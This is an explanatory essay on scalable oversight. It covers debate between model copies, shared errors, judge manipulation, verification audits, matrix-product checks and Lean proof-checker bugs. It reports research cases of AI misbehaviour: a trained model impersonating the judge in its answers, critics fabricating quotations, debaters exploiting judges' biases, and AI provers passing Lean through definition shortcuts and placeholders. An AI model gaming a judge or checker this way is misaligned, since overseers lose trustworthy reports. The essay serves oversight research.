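A judge's systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because a debater can learn where they are. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a debate that tolerates a limited number of them. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may also overwrite the human's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive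 errors on any set of questions within that limit.

It is difficult to decide which questions to count when measuring how often human judges are wrong. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters may steer every dispute towards strange questions within that 1%, and the judge could be wrong every time. The developer can observe which questions the debaters send to the judge, but still has to assume something about how often people get those questions right.

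Bob's list of questions to overwrite would also be far too long to write down. The post suggests freezing a copy of Bob, nicknamed Cliff, before the debate begins. For each question that comes up, Cliff says whether to overwrite the human's answer, and the developer tests him on random questions to check that he doesn't overwrite too many. Copies are useful here because both debaters can predict what Cliff will do.

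A commenter on the post objected that Bob might use his whole allowance on the few questions that matter to the claim under debate, so Alice could lose with almost any argument she could not prove by herself. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. The reply was that larger teams of experts could estimate it for some questions. Otherwise, a developer could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful results and then lower it slightly. This would show how much error the method can tolerate, but not how much people actually make.

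Another possible defence is a diverse jury. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that such a jury might reduce the risk. The paper is concerned with the worst claim that a debater could steer the jury towards, so a low average error rate offers little reassurance.

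If five independent judges are each wrong about a question 20% of the time, their majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If a debater finds a question on which each judge is wrong 70% of the time, the majority is wrong about 84% of the time, and adding judges with the same weakness raises that error rate further. A diverse jury helps if a question that misleads one judge usually does not mislead most of the others.

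*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much extra judges improve a vote. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, K judges reduce the variance of the vote as much as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges would. With ρ = 0.8, three judges are equivalent to about 1.15 independent judges, and seven to about 1.2. In the paper's tests, the best models made most of the same mistakes, and the best three-judge jury beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. If a developer replaces the human judge with a panel of similar AI models, the judges can therefore share errors, just as the debaters can.

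## Experiments on debate and criticism between models

A copy is a useful opponent only if it finds flaws that the first copy missed and the judge accepts its objections. The probabilities of these two events are d and j in the formula for the final error rate. Several experiments give a rough idea of their size, although most of the researchers were asking more broadly whether debate helps a weak judge supervise a stronger model.

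### Debaters who know more than the judge

The clearest early successes came from reading-comprehension tests in which the debaters could see a long text and the judge could not. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong language models helped a weaker judge, and that more persuasive debaters helped it more. Their baseline was *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained a model by self-play on questions from the same collection, with each debater defending the wrong answer half the time, and the judge's accuracy improved. Kenton and colleagues (2024) let the judge see the same material as the debaters on mathematics, coding and logic tasks, and found smaller gains or none.

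According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate also loses some of its advantage in the reading tests when the judge can see the text, which suggests that part of the benefit came from debaters quoting evidence. Hiding the text from the judge does not test shared ignorance, because both debaters have read it. In the medical example, this would be like both copies of the model having read the peanut trials when the judge had not.

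### One model as author and critic

The same paper comes much closer to testing what a copy can find. One model wrote an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The judge could see everything except the tests and reference solutions. In the baseline, called consultancy, the model that wrote the answer defended it. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

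The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. They also had another language model review how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts of the critics' decisions.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score, in points | Judge checked: consultancy → debate | Wrong answers the critic endorsed |
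|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% | 37% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, though the first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. The changes in the last two pairings are too small to distinguish from zero. The team recommends checking in advance whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge verifies criticism. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped and both failed in the other two, so these five pairings cannot show which condition matters more.

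In one successful debate, the problem was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The program rejected totals below n, but the critic argued that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge confirmed this with a test case that neither side had raised. In an unsuccessful debate, the critic pointed out that a program failed when n was 0. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for that case, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

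The last column bears most directly on shared errors. Even when asked to assess the answer, a copy endorsed between 22% and 53% of its own model's mistakes. The review found that critics that endorsed a mistake had nearly always accepted the author's framing, for example by checking a grid against the author's rule instead of against the examples. Critics can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, so they probably found valid objections to fewer mistakes than the 47% to 78% they rejected. However, these critics were free to agree, and an opponent told to attack the answer might find more.

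Judges that trusted a good critic also missed the errors it missed. In the successful pairings, the judge scored within three points of the critic. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answers, it wrongly approved 16% of all the puzzles and wrongly rejected 21%. After reading the critic's opening statement, it wrongly rejected fewer than 1% but wrongly approved 19%, close to the critic's own 20%. Debate still produced fewer wrong approvals than consultancy, where a one-sided defence raised them to 28%. But compared with no argument, the critic mainly helped the judge accept right answers.

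Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of tasks whether it read the full debate or only the critic's first statement. For the Opus pairing, the full debate cost about $1.55 per puzzle and the shorter version $0.76. The researchers measured only the verdicts, so rebuttals might still be useful in training.

They also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, so that one model filled all three roles. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did much better without a critic. Most of the original gain therefore came from a strong model helping a weaker one, and a critic equal in strength to the judge added little.

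An earlier attempt by the same team shows how a faulty answer key can look like a shared error. On a popular set of coding tasks, debate seemed to raise the judge's rate of wrong approvals to 90%, compared with 30% for a judge that saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to the tasks, since 646 of the 1,140 had at least one flaw. In one, both debaters counted ten days from 1 to 10 January inclusive, as the specification asked, and the judge agreed, but the test required nine.

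### Training copies against each other

Training can make a model a better critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained one Gemini model both to write solutions to mathematical problems and to criticise them. The judge was a weaker Gemini model that did not change during training. It could read the solution and the critique but not the private reasoning behind them. As a baseline, the team trained the same model to win the judge's approval without a critic.

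Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on known right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without debate. The difference grew after the peak, as accuracy held steady with debate and fell without it. The model trained without debate had learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and it did so in almost every answer by 60% of the way through training.

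The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even with instructions to confirm correct solutions. A reward for winning can therefore overcome a copy's tendency to agree. Some of the extra objections pointed out real gaps in the argument, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem. When the team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and shortening its replies, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. An additional rebuttal by the solution's author helped with the weakened judge, but not with the ordinary one.

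In a separate test, the team rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do this well. The debate had therefore not drawn out everything the critic could recognise. The paper also mentions similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026) on easier problems, where accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

### Human judges and AI judges

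Carro and colleagues staged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about ten little-known developments in science and technology. No text was hidden from the human judges, but they knew little about the subjects, and the design ensured that about half of the judges started with a false general belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy baseline, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could explain.

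People did correct themselves, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing between two statements. The improvement was smaller and not statistically significant on a related statement that the debate had not covered. Groups did better, and a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges showed no consistent benefit from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. The AI judges started with far fewer errors than the people did, so debate had less to correct. This cannot fully explain the result, because the researchers also gave AI judges false starting beliefs and still found no comparable gain in most settings.

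Panels of AI judges did not significantly improve on this. When the panel members were alike, minorities with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer did. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which lends some support to the idea of a diverse jury.

Human judges are also open to manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had two AI debaters accuse different suspects in a detective story. The debaters had the whole story, but the 369 human judges saw only the debate. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, using jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim that anchors later judgements, and compared the results with those of the unaltered debates. Because only one side's wording changed, the comparison does not depend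 on whether the debaters were copies of each other.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side, which could be right or wrong, by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself, because few people saw each one. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average effect of unscreened rewrites would probably be lower. Training a debater would apply a similar selection, though, because the debater would repeat whatever won.

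### Arguing for a side the model does not believe

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. Its debates paired different models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) rather than copies of one model, and the debaters argued both sides of each question. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, saw everything the debaters saw. All four debaters had higher Elo ratings when arguing for the side they believed.

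When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it tended to rate those that went against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant than those that matched it. The arguments against the model's belief also cited more evidence. The researchers suggest that defending a position one does not hold may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people.

The judge's own opinion may explain why better-rated arguments lost. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same position about 85% of the time, regardless of which models defended it. If the judge tends to share the debaters' beliefs, a sincere debater will usually be on the side the judge already favours. In the peanut debate, the copy attacking the old advice could therefore make a good case and still lose to a judge with similar training. How often judges make this mistake is unknown,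 because the questions had no agreed answers.

### Checking a model's own answers and another model's

Studies of verification leave out the argument and ask a model whether a given answer is correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine kinds of task. The verifier saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the answer key. The researchers measured the benefit as

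gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − accuracy of the solver

If a solver keeps trying until a verifier accepts its answer, the gain in accuracy depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers. Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers. If the verifier also accepts 30% of wrong answers, about 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 60% of wrong answers, the gain is about 9 points.

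Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of other families. Part of this difference arises because a strong model's own answers leave little room for improvement. The verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers adds 27 points to a solver with 40% accuracy but only 6 to one with 90%. The rate at which verifiers accepted wrong answers is therefore better evidence than the gain in accuracy. That rate rose with the similarity between the verifier's and solver's solutions, and better solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

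Verification helped most with mathematics and logic, where checking an answer can be easier than finding one, and less with factual questions, where a verifier needs much the same knowledge to check a fact as to state it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for models checking their own answers. It measures the chance that a model rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters scored about 0.89 on school science questions but 0.67 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

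*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors that a model repeats every time. The researchers used a second model to help find errors in a Qwen model's answers. A helper from another series did better than a Qwen helper of the same size, and larger Qwen helpers did better than smaller ones. A client may therefore have to choose between a different model and a stronger one.

A copy can also miss a mistake simply because the mistake appears in its own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either in a model's reply or in the user's message, then measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The *self-correction blind spot* is

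1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, its blind spot is 65%. The average for 14 models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models mostly had the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the problem largely to training examples, which seldom show anyone making a mistake and correcting it.

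This is good news for debate between copies, since the opponent reads the answer as someone else's. But the inserted errors were ones the model might never have made itself. When Tsui showed models their own errors as part of a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch many of the rest. The critics in the code and puzzle experiments rejected far more of their own model's mistakes, but they were told to assess the answer and did not have to supply a better one.

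The blind spot was small or absent in models trained to reason at length. These models often check their own work as they go, and Lu and colleagues found signs of this in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models. A wrong answer from such a model has usually passed one check already, so a copy of the model is less likely to find the error.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies compared judged debates between copies of one model with the same debates between different models. The verification studies vary the model but have no debate. The DeepMind team tried ready-made critics that did not learn during training, and the results were no better than with no critic. That probably reflects the lack of joint training more than any difference in knowledge.

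The studies also did not isolate a question on which both copies were known to share an error and then tell one copy to attack that error. In the code and puzzle experiments, the critic could agree. DeepMind rewarded its critic for attacking, but did not separate out the mistakes that the critic would have made itself. Carro and colleagues assigned sides, but chose subjects that the public knew little about rather than ones that Opus got wrong.

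Such a test would be fairly easy to set up. After experts had confirmed the answer key, researchers could ask a model many open-ended questions, 100 times each, and keep those on which it gave the same wrong answer at least 95 times. They would then have a copy of the model and a different model of similar ability attack each wrong answer. Both would also attack right answers that the model gave just as consistently, to show how often an attack misleads the judge. Experts could sort the errors into faulty reasoning and false facts, and count how often each attacker found a valid objection and how often the judge accepted it. If copies did as well as the other model on faulty reasoning but much worse on false facts, developers would know which questions they could leave to self-play debate.

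## Catching an error on which every prover agrees

The experts in such an experiment would already know the right answers, but a client with an ordinary job does not. When every prover agrees, the client needs evidence from outside the exchange. The client can get it in several ways, but each has drawbacks and misses certain shared errors.

### Random audits

The most direct method is to recompute a random sample of the agreed answers in a way that the client trusts. Suppose shared errors occur at rate e and the client recomputes a fraction q of n answers. The chance of missing every error is

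(1 − qe)ⁿ

If e = 0.001, q = 0.01 and n = 100,000, about 100 answers are wrong, the client recomputes about 1,000, and it has a 37% chance of finding no error. Recomputing 3,000 answers lowers that chance to 5%. In general, a 95% chance of finding an error takes about 3/e recomputations, however many answers the client has. If errors affect one answer in a million, the client needs about three million recomputations.

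An audit corrects only the answers in the sample, so nearly all of the 100 wrong answers would remain. But shared errors often have a common cause, so finding one error can lead to the rest. If a numerical library mishandled a pattern in the data, the client can redo every job that contains the pattern. An audit that finds no errors is less informative. After 1,000 recomputations without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

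The formula assumes that the audit detects every wrong answer it examines. If it detects only a share s of them, qe becomes qes. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which presents a method for auditing companies that run language models, gives an example in which a server cheats on a tenth of requests and the audit detects only 1% of the altered answers. About 3,000 audits then give a 95% chance of detecting the cheating. The method relies on cryptographic proofs. At the ten-thousandfold overhead that Arun and colleagues cite, 3,000 proofs would take as much computation as 30 million ordinary requests, or 3% of a day's work for a service that answers a billion requests a day.

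For some shared errors, s is zero. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a network in which strangers run language models for one another. Its rules specify the weights, software, settings and types of hardware for each audit. This makes the results comparable, but an auditor who follows the rules will repeat any mistake in the specified software. To find such a mistake, the client has to audit with different software, and even that does not help if the error is in the specification.

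The network chooses which jobs to audit by combining each job's receipt with a random number that it publishes only after the deadline for logging receipts. The operator therefore cannot quietly skip inconvenient answers. Servers also cannot predict which jobs the network will audit, which deters cheating but has no effect on accidental errors.

Audits can take much less computing than duplicating every job. *SETI@home* (2025) describes a project that searched radio signals for signs of alien life on volunteers' computers. At first it sent every job to two volunteers, which halved its computing power. It later stopped duplicating most jobs for computers with a record of matching results, but still checked them at random. Comparing two volunteers' results can expose an overheating processor or a volunteer who fakes results, but not a bug in a version of the program that both volunteers run.

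A client can also check random parts of a single long job. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers a computation of 1,000 blocks in which an attacker has altered 100. Checking ten blocks at random finds an altered one about 65% of the time. If an accidental fault affects only one block, the same check finds it 1% of the time.

### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Some results are much easier to check than to compute. An important example is the product of two matrices, because multiplying matrices is most of the work of running a neural network. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast test for this in 1977. Suppose every prover claims that AB = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. As Alexandrova and Lei (2013) explain in *CSE525*, a set of lecture notes, the client proceeds as follows:

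1. Choose a random vector r of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br) without ever computing AB.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two vectors differ, reject C. If they match, repeat with a new r.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provers all report a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the client rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), and the client misses the error.

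A wrong product passes each trial with probability at most one half. To see why, let D = AB − C and suppose the entry of D in row i and column j is not zero. Fix every entry of r except the jth. Changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of Dr, so at most one of the two choices makes the ith entry of Dr zero. A wrong product therefore passes 20 trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

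Each trial takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product by the standard method takes n³. For n = 10,000, 20 trials therefore take 0.6% as many multiplications. The check can be slower than these counts suggest, because processors handle one large multiplication more efficiently than many small ones. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that ten trials, done one after another, took 3% to 12% as long as the matrix multiplication itself for matrices with at least 16,384 rows, and 2 to 29 times as long for small matrices. Combining the ten trials into one operation made the check six to seven times faster on an NVIDIA H100.

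The test does not depend on what caused the error. It can expose a logic bug in every server's chip or a mistake in a library they all use, and the provers' agreement has no influence on it. But there are several limits on where a client can use it:

- *Maverick* (2026) points out that the test saves no work when the computation multiplies a matrix by a single vector, as a language model does when it writes one word at a time for one user. If the matrix stays the same, the client can do most of the checking work once and reuse it, as long as the provers don't learn r.
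- The client needs the matrices. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that a provider who keeps its weights secret cannot make the test possible just by publishing a cryptographic commitment to them.
- The proof assumes exact arithmetic. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) uses a version for floating-point numbers that accepts small differences, with a tolerance based on measurements from honest graphics processors. Faults smaller than the tolerance can pass.

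Even a perfect test of every matrix product would not catch the wrong advice in the peanut question, because the arithmetic behind it is correct.

### Changing the question

If a program is wrong on only a few inputs, a client can sometimes get the right answer for one of them by running the program on other inputs. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed this method, called *self-correction*. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, notes that the method needs no second program, which might share the first one's mistakes.

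It works for linear functions, where f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Take f(x) = 3x, keeping only the remainder after division by 101, so that inputs and outputs run from 0 to 100. Suppose every prover runs a program P that is wrong on the inputs 50 to 54 and right on all the others. The client wants f(50), which is 49, but every prover gives the same wrong answer. The client can instead choose a random y, ask for P(y) and P(50 − y), and add the two:

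| y | 50 − y | P(y) | P(50 − y) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 33 | 51 | 99 | 150, which leaves 49 |
| 80 | −30, which becomes 71 | 38 | 11 | 49 |

Since y is random, 50 − y is also equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. y and 50 − y each have a 5 in 101 chance of being one of the bad inputs, so a round gives a wrong sum at most 10% of the time. The client repeats this with new values of y and takes the most common sum. After 11 rounds, that sum is wrong with probability at most about 0.03%.

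The difficulty function θ equals 1 at input 50, meaning every prover errs there, so adding more provers with the same program would never help. Self-correction instead varies the input, so its success depends on the average of θ over inputs, which is only 5%.

The client must first establish that the program P is right on most inputs. It can choose random pairs x and y and check whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, another set of lecture notes, proves that if a fraction δ of all pairs fail this check, and δ is below 1/16, the program agrees with some linear function on all but at most a fraction 2δ of inputs. This guarantee can fail for larger δ. For example, a function that returns 1 if x leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, −1 if it leaves remainder 2, and 0 otherwise fails the check on only two ninths of pairs, yet it differs from the nearest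 linear function on two thirds of inputs.

The program may also be close to the wrong linear function. If all the programmers misread 3 as 5, the program computes 5x and passes every time. Warmbrand describes a second test that catches this by checking that P(z + 1) is 3 more than P(z). The client has to know that 3 is the right number, so the test doesn't help if the specification is wrong and the number should have been 5.

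Self-correction also requires many calls to the program. Warmbrand's procedure for correcting a program that multiplies two numbers and takes a remainder works if the program is wrong on up to a sixteenth of inputs. It takes about 660 calls per answer to guarantee an error probability below one in a million. The preliminary test takes more than 50,000 calls, though the client needs to run it only once. Self-correction is harder for polynomials. For a polynomial of degree 99, the condition in *Self-Correcting Polynomial Programs* (1996) requires 100 calls per round and a program that is wrong on at most one input in 400.

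The method works for any function f that is *random self-reducible*, which means an easy calculation can recover f(x) from the values of f at random inputs. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) gives a formal definition. Multiplication of whole numbers, polynomials or matrices qualifies. Open-ended questions seldom do. For example, no formula recovers the right age for introducing peanuts from the answers to random medical questions. Rewording the question isn't a substitute, because the provers' answers to every version would depend on the same false belief.

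Changing a question's form can still expose superficial errors. When Ding reordered the answer options of 48 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same content for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for 35%. An answer that changes with the order of the options is suspect, though a model may also make the same mistake in every order.

### Planted errors

A client can estimate how many errors its checks miss by planting known mistakes among the provers' results. Suppose it plants 100, and its critics find 80 of them along with 40 other errors. If both kinds are equally easy to find, those 40 are 80% of the unplanted errors, so there were 50 and ten remain undetected.

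But natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones. If the critics find only 20% of the natural errors, there were 200 and 160 remain. People can plant only mistakes they can think of, whereas the natural errors that matter here are ones every prover has missed. A critic that shares the provers' assumptions may easily spot a wrong digit but accept the false belief behind a wrong answer. Tsui found a gap of this kind between the errors he inserted and the models' own.

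*RouteAudit* (2026) shows how much the result depends on which errors the tester plants. One experiment tested a hash-based check for changes in a system's logs. The check caught every case of the ten kinds of tampering it was designed to detect, with no false alarms. But it missed all 4,000 cases in which an outside service had changed or results varied between runs. A tester who had planted only those ten kinds of tampering would have estimated that the check missed nothing.

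Some planted errors turn out not to be errors. Nogueira and colleagues checked their tests by making small changes to correct programs, and the tests caught 86.1% of the changes on average. Some of the missed changes had no effect on what the program did, so no test could have caught them.

Mistakes that provers have shared in the past are a better source of planted errors, such as using the circumcircle where the missile specification calls for the smallest enclosing circle. Experts must confirm each mistake, and published examples may lose their value once models have trained on them.

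### Choosing provers by how they fail

The client can also try to make unanimous errors rarer by choosing provers that tend to fail on different inputs. Using models from different companies does not guarantee this. Nogueira and colleagues scored how much the failures of each pair of models overlapped, with 0 meaning no more overlap than chance would produce. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80, while Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, also from different companies, scored 2.40. The client therefore has to measure joint failures, preferably on inputs at the limits of what the problems allow, where the average score was 3.39 instead of 2.04.

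These measurements need many questions with known answers. If two models are both wrong on ten of 1,000 test questions, their true rate of joint failure could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If a client compares hundreds of pairs and picks the one with the fewest joint failures, that pair's low count is probably partly luck, so the client should test the pair again on new questions.

Without known answers, the client can use the compression measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* to shortlist candidate provers. The measure was most informative on the very difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where its rank correlation with shared errors was −0.45. Choosing models whose answers differ in meaning seems less useful, because the average correlation between differences in meaning and shared errors was close to zero after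 controlling for accuracy.

A prover that fails on different inputs may also be weaker. Suppose a client asks yes-or-no questions of a model that is wrong 5% of the time and wants a second prover. A copy is wrong on 80% of the questions that the first model misses. A weaker model is wrong on 15% of all questions but only half of those that the first model misses. The table shows how often the client ends up with a wrong answer:

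| Second prover | Both wrong | Disputes | Final error, perfect judge | Final error, judge wrong in 10% of disputes | Final error, judge wrong in 20% of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| Weaker model | 2.5% | 15% | 2.5% | 4% | 5.5% |

The weaker model is the better choice if the judge is wrong in fewer than about 11.5% of disputes. Above that rate, the harm from its extra disputes outweighs the benefit of its different knowledge. Diversity is therefore preferable when the referee can run the disputed step exactly, but a copy may work better when the judge is fallible.

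If every candidate prover makes the same mistake, choosing among them does not help. In Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, all four were marked wrong on six of 46 questions, although the answer key may contain errors on some of these.

### Proofs and independent proof checkers

For mathematical claims and properties of programs, the client can demand a proof that a computer can check. Provers may all believe a false statement, but none can give a valid proof of it if the logical rules are sound. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a proof is a piece of code, and a relatively small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows the rules. The client then doesn't need any prover to be honest, but it does need the kernel to be correct and the formal statement to match the claim.

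The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. The kernel accepted the disproof because of a missing check. The bug could be used to prove any statement, and Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour after receiving the report. It was the second such fix that month. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the earlier bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later reported three more bugs found by AI testing, according to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026).

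An obvious precaution is to run a second checker that somebody else wrote. Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in Rust, did not have the bug that Kumar exploited. Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, lists the correctness of Lean's kernel among the assumptions behind Comparator, a tool for checking proofs that may be dishonest. If the user also turns on nanoda, only one of the two checkers has to be correct, which is the at-least-one-honest assumption applied to proof checkers.

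Kumar's proof also got past an older version of nanoda. According to the Lean developers, as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the two checkers had unrelated bugs. The part of the proof that Lean's kernel never inspected contained an expression that the older nanoda wrongly accepted. An honest mathematician would be very unlikely to trigger both bugs by accident, but someone who searches for bugs can combine them in one proof. Multiplying the two checkers' failure rates would therefore badly understate the risk from an attacker. Users also need current versions of both checkers, since nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Lean's came to light.

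A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Counting checkers can therefore overstate how independent they are. Many checkers are now available, and Lean Kernel Arena compares ones written in languages as different as C++, Haskell and C#. Running a second one takes little time. Checking Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, took the official kernel 33.7 minutes and the checker nanoda 16, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*.

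*The Equational Theories Project* (2025) makes clear that adding checkers gives no protection against a wrong statement. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A prover can therefore validly prove that two different numbers can have a difference of zero, and every correct checker will accept the proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes twelve automatic tests for such hazards. One looks for subtractions a − b and tries to prove that b is no larger than a.

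AI provers exploit such gaps. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in one group of AI agents, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, 19 of 44 accepted proofs used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. Lean can expose the placeholder by listing every assumption behind a proof. To catch a shortcut in a definition, somebody who understands the problem has to read the definitions, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. Two people could also write the formal statement separately and ask a prover to show that the versions are equivalent. If the versions are not equivalent, at least one is wrong, but two people who misunderstood the problem in the same way would write equivalent statements.
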